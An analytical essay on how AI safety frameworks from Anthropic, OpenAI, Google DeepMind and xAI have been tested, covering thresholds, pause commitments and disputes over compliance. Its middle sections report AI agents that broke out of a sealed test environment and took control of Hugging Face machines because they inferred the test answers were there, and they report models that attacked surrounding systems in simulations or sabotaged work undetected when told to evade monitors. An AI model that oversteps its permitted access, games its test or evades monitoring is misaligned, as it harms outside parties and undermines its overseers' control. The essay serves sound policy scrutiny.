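# Responsible scaling policies and real incidents: what has been tested, and what untested safety commitments can show

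## What do AI safety frameworks promise, and what would count as a test?

An AI safety framework is a company's written plan for managing the most severe risks from the advanced AI models it builds, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. The company describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to check its models for them, and outlines the protections it will apply when it finds them. Most frameworks also contain a pause clause, which covers when the company will stop training a model or withhold it from the public.

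Companies began to publish safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that measures dangerous abilities in AI models, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine had set conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still choose their own thresholds.

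### The if-then form

Most frameworks promise that if a model can do X, safeguard Y will be in place or work on the model will stop. X is a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability. Y can be any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, from training the model to refuse certain requests to guarding the computers that store it.

This kind of framework goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the organisation published under its earlier name, ARC Evals. "Scaling" here means training ever larger and more capable models. As ARC Evals defined it, a responsible scaling policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or scaling up models until the protections improve. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published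 its own policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. "RSP" now usually means Anthropic's document, while other companies chose other names for theirs.

*The current state of RSPs*, a forum post written about a year later, gives the main reason for making the promise conditional: people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond when they do. An executive who thinks no model will help a novice make a pathogen this decade can sign the same commitment as a colleague who expects one to do so next spring. But apart from the expense of checking the models, the promise requires very little of a company until the condition is met, so signing it reveals little about what the company would do then. METR had hoped adoption would reveal more, writing that it should "ideally be a strong and reliable signal" of how likely a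 developer is to notice danger and react to it properly.

### Three current versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, pairs each threshold with a plan. One threshold concerns models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The plan for it begins, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards that includes classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft. The policy also lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic first separated its own plans from its industry recommendations in the February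 2026 rewrite, in which it also gave up its earlier unconditional promise to pause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model could reach this level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

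Taken literally, the word "specified" means that the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard down. A separate passage requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk during development, so anyone who judges OpenAI's conduct at this level has to read the two together.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, a model that reaches one goes to outside users "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and the governance function is an internal review body. When the danger is misuse by outsiders, DeepMind can keep training the model and using it in-house without this review, although its rules on protecting the model from theft still apply. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast,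 applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

All three companies judge their own cases. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and a separate trust must also approve when the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

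Under the other two frameworks, a company's obligations also depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. DeepMind may treat the added risk from its own release as low when similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available.

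The frameworks' commitments are also less detailed than an outsider might expect. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. Google DeepMind may choose specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold. There is good reason for this, since Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid and that its most accurate evaluations changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. But less detailed commitments make it harder to tell when a company has broken them.

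### Four ways to test a framework

People who call the frameworks untested can mean several different things, and evidence on one of them may settle nothing about the others.

The trigger test is whether a company acts when a model reaches a threshold. To pass, the company has to notice the ability, admit to it, and then apply the safeguards or stop. It can fail without any visible breach if its evaluations are too weak to find the ability, or if it moves the threshold as the model approaches. Not every change to a threshold is suspicious. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026 and gave its reasons. The July revision said that a model would not cross the threshold if overall AI progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to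 capture the onset of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. Even if a reader accepts that argument, the threshold has still moved.

The compliance test checks whether a company did what it committed to in writing. For example, in its record of changes to the RSP, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short of the letter of the policy in the first year. It completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some placeholder tasks in an evaluation of autonomy without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

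That is easy to believe of the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more serious, because an evaluation that underrates a model can miss that it has crossed a threshold, and the measures that the threshold should trigger are then not taken. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so the same delay would no longer count as a breach, which shows that a company can return to compliance by changing its policy as well as by changing its conduct.

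Compliance therefore has to be distinguished from effectiveness, which is whether following the framework reduces harm. A company can follow or break a rule that has no effect on harm. Google DeepMind has committed to reviewing, at least once a year, both whether its framework is fit for managing the risks and whether the company has adhered to it. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would be useful, but it would not show that any of the safeguards work.

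That requires a safeguard test, in which an attacker tries to get past the measure. The attacker may be a criminal, a team hired to act like one (a red team), or the model itself. OpenAI commits to identifying a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it must reach. How much such a measurement shows depends on who was attacking. If a filter has stopped hobbyists for a year, that is little evidence that it would stop a state intelligence service.

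The response test begins after a failure, when someone has to notice it, stop it, and tell the people affected and the public. If-then commitments are mainly about prevention, and companies have put much of their material on response elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations and accompanies the Preparedness Framework, includes a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. OpenAI has also published some time targets that an outsider could in principle check. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

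### One commitment, several results

The commitment to protect model weights shows how these results can differ. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its maker's safeguards. METR found provisions on weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks.

Suppose a company finds that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and announces that stricter security now applies to the model's weights. The company has passed the trigger test. An auditor then checks each requirement of the security standard and finds that more than one person must authorise access to the weights, staff must use a hardware key, and logs go to a central store. (Anthropic described controls like these in its October 2024 plans.) Since all the required controls are in place, the company also passes the compliance test.

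If a trusted engineer with expert knowledge of the systems copied the weights and left, the safeguard would have failed, but Anthropic might still have complied fully with its ASL-3 security standard. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the few employees able to steal the weights do not change the risk much. It reasoned that the biological danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's refusals across the board, is more likely than theft to give them that access.

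A theft of model weights also tests the company's response. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoy weights, which give a reliable alarm because nobody has an honest reason to touch them. If the alarm sounds within the hour and the company warns the authorities, it has responded well, though it protected the weights poorly. If no alarm sounds, the company's records will look the same as if nothing had been stolen, so a clean record is weak evidence unless one also knows how good the detection is.

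A company can also fail to comply with its framework and still be secure. It might miss a deadline for reviewing access permissions while a competent red team fails for months to get near the model weights. It might also overlook a threshold and suffer no harm because its ordinary security was already strong enough. Google DeepMind says its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends.

DeepMind could also comply with its framework and still be easy to steal from if other developers are careless. The framework recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from RAND, an American research institute, but DeepMind may accept a lower level if it matches what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic makes an unconditional promise about the highest levels. DeepMind recommends RAND's level 4 for a model that can fully automate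 the work of any of Google's AI research teams, and stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic recommends roughly the same level to the industry, but promises only to pursue ambitious security research projects itself.

### Incidents, near misses and exercises

Evidence for these tests comes from incidents, near misses and exercises. An incident is an unplanned event in which a safeguard failed or was needed, and harm or unauthorised access occurred outside the test. A near miss is a safeguard failure or warning sign that caused no outside harm. An exercise is a planned rehearsal, from a discussion around a table to an unannounced live drill.

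An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. If an agent breaks out of a sealed test environment and a second barrier stops it at the edge of the company's network, that is a near miss. If it reaches another firm's servers, that is an incident. If the company told it to try to break out, to see whether the barriers hold, that is an exercise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such exercises, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside sealed environments.

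Until 2025, critics were largely right that nothing had tested the frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic noted that models under its lower tier of safeguards had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Until a model reaches a threshold, nobody can observe whether a company will respond as it promised. The existing evidence covered compliance with routine duties, as in Anthropic's account of its late evaluations, and the performance of safeguards under simulated attack.

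On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then it had paused part of its training for two weeks, both because of this evidence and because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After these events, nobody can call the frameworks untested without qualification, but it does not follow that they passed. Anyone who calls them untested has to specify the commitment, the version of the text it appears in, and the kind of test it has not faced.

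The version matters because the texts keep changing. Anthropic's RSP went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would rework the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes a framework still in progress that would codify the company's new training practices, including safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough to proceed with. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. OpenAI's behavior in July is evidence about the rules and safeguards it had then, and about the later ones only to the extent that the same people and habits shape them.

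## What did companies do when a model reached a danger threshold?

Anthropic's policy faced an early test in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied the safeguards and called the step precautionary.

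OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a browser and other tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the High level in biology under its Preparedness Framework, but it treated the agent as High anyway. A model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It then needs tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before release. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

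Both companies acted on weaker evidence than their rules required, which counts in their favour. But neither decision kept a model from the public, because each company announced the safeguards when it released the model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. At that level the framework calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and help for people who defend computer systems. It also calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. These are supposed to prevent or catch a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

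The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). OpenAI's safety report on the model acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*).

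The framework gives OpenAI some support. Its table of thresholds lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risk column, where they introduce the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's own monitoring. One can argue that the safeguards exist to meet that danger and are pointless without it. But the safeguards column, where a reader would look to learn what OpenAI has to do, contains no such condition. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, and theirs seems the more natural reading.

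Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company was not consistently cautious. It applied safeguards as a precaution because it was unsure whether the model was High in cybersecurity. But it left safeguards out when it was unsure whether the model had long-range autonomy, which, according to Gallagher, the company said it had no robust way to evaluate.

Nobody had the authority to settle the matter before the release, and nobody has settled it since. In July, after OpenAI's agents had spent days breaking into outside systems, Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy". OpenAI's February defence would not cover a model with long-range autonomy.

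### Disputes at Google and xAI

Gallagher also describes a dispute at Google over whether an update should have triggered new evaluations. Google's framework commits it to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

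When the Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (a summary of a model's abilities and tests). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven. A jump on a puzzle benchmark does not show that a model has become more dangerous, but this one seems large enough to count as a material increase in performance.

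Even when a rule sets a numerical limit, companies can still dispute which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, set such a limit in its framework, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a model that acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do.

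### Had OpenAI's models already reached Critical in July?

None of these thresholds required a company to stop developing a model. OpenAI's Critical level does, and the intrusion at Hugging Face started an argument about whether one of the company's models had reached it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and an unreleased research prototype took part in the intrusion while the company was testing their hacking skills. The prototype carried out most of it.

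Under the definition OpenAI adopted in 2025, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* remarked at the time that the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high".

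On 25 July Nolan reported that three critics thought OpenAI's models had probably met the threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that on his reading "it looks awfully like" the prototype had. Johnson said that a plain reading supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

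Johnson also noted that OpenAI might dispute the conclusion because the flaws that the models exploited may not have covered "all severity levels". The company could insist on something worse, such as control over the core of an operating system. But that objection applies only to the first condition, because the second does not mention severity. The July attack comes closer to meeting the second condition.

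According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, to reach the internet. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They then ran code on 41 of its production machines and gained the equivalent of administrator control over a cluster of its computers. They had been assigned to solve the test, and they devised the attack themselves. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July disclosure that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems", which comes close to acknowledging that the attack was novel.

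The remaining question is whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. The agents relied partly on passwords and access keys that users had left exposed on the public internet, and OpenAI could argue that this would not have worked against a well-defended target. It could also argue that many agents carried out the attack together, sharing tools and findings, whereas the framework refers to what "a model" can do. That argument is weaker, because an attacker can also run many copies of a model. The critics have a strong case under the second condition, but they cannot prove it because the framework never defines "hardened".

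On 7 August, OpenAI said that it had assessed Sol as High. It does not appear to have published a level for the prototype. On 28 July it had promised to take the results of its review to its Safety Advisory Group, but none of the technical report's ten sections is devoted to the prototype's level. The framework can cover agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and the advisory group decides unclear cases.

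OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. If the model was Critical, OpenAI stopped using it only after it had attacked another company. A formal finding would still have shown outsiders where OpenAI sets the Critical threshold, and raised the question of whether other models in development were subject to the same rule.

### Astra and the order to halt

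On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the intrusion. It announced this the next day. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

OpenAI published the formal finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this second test. It also found two unreported flaws during the test and used them in an attack.

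Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These attacks were far more direct evidence than OpenAI had when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and the company did not call the finding precautionary.

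Two days later OpenAI began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would also delay some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

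For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Other passages add duties before and after that point.

| What the framework provides | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding | Announced stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring on 7 August (OpenAI) |
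| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls and continued work that did; restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August (OpenAI) |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in training and evaluation (OpenAI) |
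| Release a highly dangerous model only once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Stated on 1 September that Astra's safeguards did so, and began the release on 3 September (OpenAI) |
| "We expect to further update" the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, but had not published it when it named Astra Critical (OpenAI) |

### Did OpenAI honour the clause?

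A defender of OpenAI would argue that the clause stops development only "until" the company works out what protections a Critical model needs. OpenAI began that work before it was sure that Astra was Critical. It paused whatever fell short of the new requirements, which were in place by 1 September. On this reading, the halt had already served its purpose before the formal finding, and no further halt was needed.

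The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report, describes how the company encrypted copies of the model, tightened access controls, and set up monitors that alert staff who can stop a task. OpenAI also required a version of Astra to pass new alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent, and then restricted its use for a period.

A critic would reply that OpenAI never halted Astra's development. OpenAI knew from 7 August that the model might be Critical, and the framework's extra safeguards apply to models that have reached that level or are "forecasted to reach" it. Yet some training and evaluation continued throughout. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the run for future versions of Astra, four days before it told the public that the current version was Critical. Pausing the workloads that fail a security check is narrower than the clause's requirement to "halt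 further development".

The critic can also object that OpenAI has not published a standard for Critical safeguards comparable to its guidance for High. An appendix to the framework gives examples of High safeguards and ways to measure them. For Critical, OpenAI has described many measures across several posts, but it has not publicly set out how well they must work. The halt was supposed to end when the company finished specifying the Critical standard, and an outsider cannot tell when that happened.

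How much OpenAI had to halt depends on what "development" means. If it means each piece of work on a model, OpenAI could resume each workload once it met the new controls, but if it means the whole project, OpenAI should have stopped all work until the standard was complete. The second reading fits the wording better, since someone who wanted a selective pause is unlikely to have written "halt". But a total stop might also have delayed safety research on Astra, because it is difficult to design safeguards for a model that nobody is allowed to run. In August OpenAI said that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

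The table of thresholds sets no conditions for releasing a Critical model to the public. For this release, OpenAI relied on the general test of whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it offered some evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In a simulation of the July test, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

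These are real improvements, but the framework's test is whether the remaining risk is low enough, and a comparison with an earlier model cannot show that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to explain that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

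OpenAI can defend its conduct under the letter of the clause, if one accepts a halt in parts and an unpublished standard. It is harder to argue that the company did what an ordinary reader in 2025 would have expected, which was to announce a Critical finding, stop, publish the standard, and then resume. OpenAI made the formal announcement last, when it was almost ready to release the model.

The episode is also poor evidence of what the framework would have achieved by itself. OpenAI had begun to tighten its research environment after the intrusion, before it suspected that Astra was Critical. Without the intrusion, OpenAI might have had much less in place by 7 August.

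### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said its approach had to go beyond the current Preparedness Framework. It promised a revised version that would combine its new safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect future models and the environments they run in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. The Next Web, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, added that in July the company had dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations in developing its approach.

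OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November, when it gave an updated account of its safeguards. The April 2025 text is therefore still the one to hold the company to, and its entry for Critical refers to a standard that OpenAI has not yet specified there. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but that was a forecast and did not bind the company. The plan was still sensible, because rules for the most dangerous models are easier to write fairly before a finished product is waiting for approval.

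In its September guidelines for safety cases, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. If the new framework adopts this rule, the requirement will apply to a training run without anyone first having to agree that the model is Critical. That would remove one source of argument, though OpenAI would still judge whether its own documentation was good enough.

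OpenAI has changed the consequences of reaching a threshold before. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version from 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and keep developing only those that scored "high" or below. The 2025 version dropped the medium level, and the test became whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the changes, which also allowed OpenAI to take a rival's release of a similar model into account. Astra might also have passed under the old rule, since OpenAI would have done the scoring. But OpenAI would have had to publish a claim that the remaining risk was medium, which is more definite than a claim that it is sufficiently small.

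### Why companies are weak judges of their own thresholds

Under OpenAI's framework, automated tests give a first indication that a model has reached a threshold, but the decision "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgment makes sense because tests can mislead in both directions, and OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Judgment also lets a company act early, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but it equally lets a company delay if it doesn't want to act.

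The people who make that judgment know that a positive finding will burden their company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" when explaining why Anthropic gave up its binding promise to pause. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he does not believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result. Karnofsky's account deserves weight because he supported the policy and saw it from inside.

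A company has a strong incentive to find that its model falls just short of a threshold if crossing it means a ruinous halt. When crossing it means only some extra safeguards, the company can more easily be candid, but the finding restrains it much less. The record so far fits this pattern. Companies were willing to treat models as dangerous on uncertain evidence when they could release them anyway. At the one level that called for a halt, OpenAI published no finding on the prototype, and it made the finding on Astra when it considered the safeguards ready.

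A company may report that a model has reached a danger threshold and release it soon afterwards because it planned well and had its safeguards ready. A company that delayed its findings until the safeguards were ready would produce the same sequence of announcements. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know when test results first reached decision-makers and what advice the leadership rejected. OpenAI's framework commits the company to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally. For major releases, OpenAI must also publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for going ahead. But it may redact or summarise this material, and the framework does not expressly require it to publish those dates or any rejected advice.

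## Have promises to pause been kept?

Anthropic made the industry's best-known promise to pause in the first version of its RSP, in September 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the central passage: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The promise applied whenever Anthropic's ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

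The second version, from October 2024, retained the promise but reworded it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But the policy also gave the company an alternative to stopping. In version 2.2, Anthropic said that if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

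### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic committed to delaying its work in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The policy's working definition of "highly capable" was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

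Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

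Neither situation covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, a scenario Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Both also depend on facts about rivals that Anthropic acknowledges in the policy it may not have. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees this part of the policy as a signal of intentions and rates both its upsides and its downsides as "pretty low" (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

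Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it had retained.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

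Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of a forecast. Other companies had adopted similar written commitments, but it was doubtful whether they would really stop.

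Anthropic also argued that it could not meet some of its security goals alone. People generally understood the higher levels of its old policy to require protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic pointed out that RAND considers its own top security level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined and could have defined them to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

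The thresholds were also less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade them.

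### The case against binding promises

Karnofsky is more critical of the old promise than the company is. He worked with METR on the original idea of RSPs in 2023 and says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He believes a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target, even if the commitment is not ironclad. As evidence he cites Anthropic's defences against attempts to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he doubts would be as strong without something like the RSP.

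In Karnofsky's view, the promise did harm at the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against governments in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements did not apply soon. The prospect of a pause also put pressure on Anthropic when it judged whether its models had crossed a threshold.

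Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and its rivals would benefit. He can imagine circumstances in which it should pause anyway, and has described some in a private document, but he is not confident enough in them to turn them into a commitment.

This is a good argument against promising to stop at the first sign of danger, when a company cannot yet convince anyone else, but a weaker one against making any binding promises at all. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning, but suggest some less demanding commitments that it could have made unconditionally, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. They also think risk reports cannot fully replace the old promise. A pause would convince people that Anthropic took the danger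 seriously, while a report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company carried on.

### People relied on the promise

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic "broke promises, that people relied upon". He says many people who feared AI had treated the policies as a compromise, in which companies could keep developing models on the understanding that they would stop if they could not do so safely.

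Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, made the same complaint in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company's hands. In one exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had been explaining what the text said, which was separate from whether Anthropic might change it.

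Habryka compared this to a website that assures a user it will never share private messages, then amends its privacy policy a week later. The comparison seems fair, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would pause, and he can't learn that from an answer that holds only until Anthropic edits the document. Habryka also said that some people based their strategy on Anthropic's security assurances. They argued that it was important to beat China to powerful AI, and assumed Anthropic could stop China from stealing the model weights.

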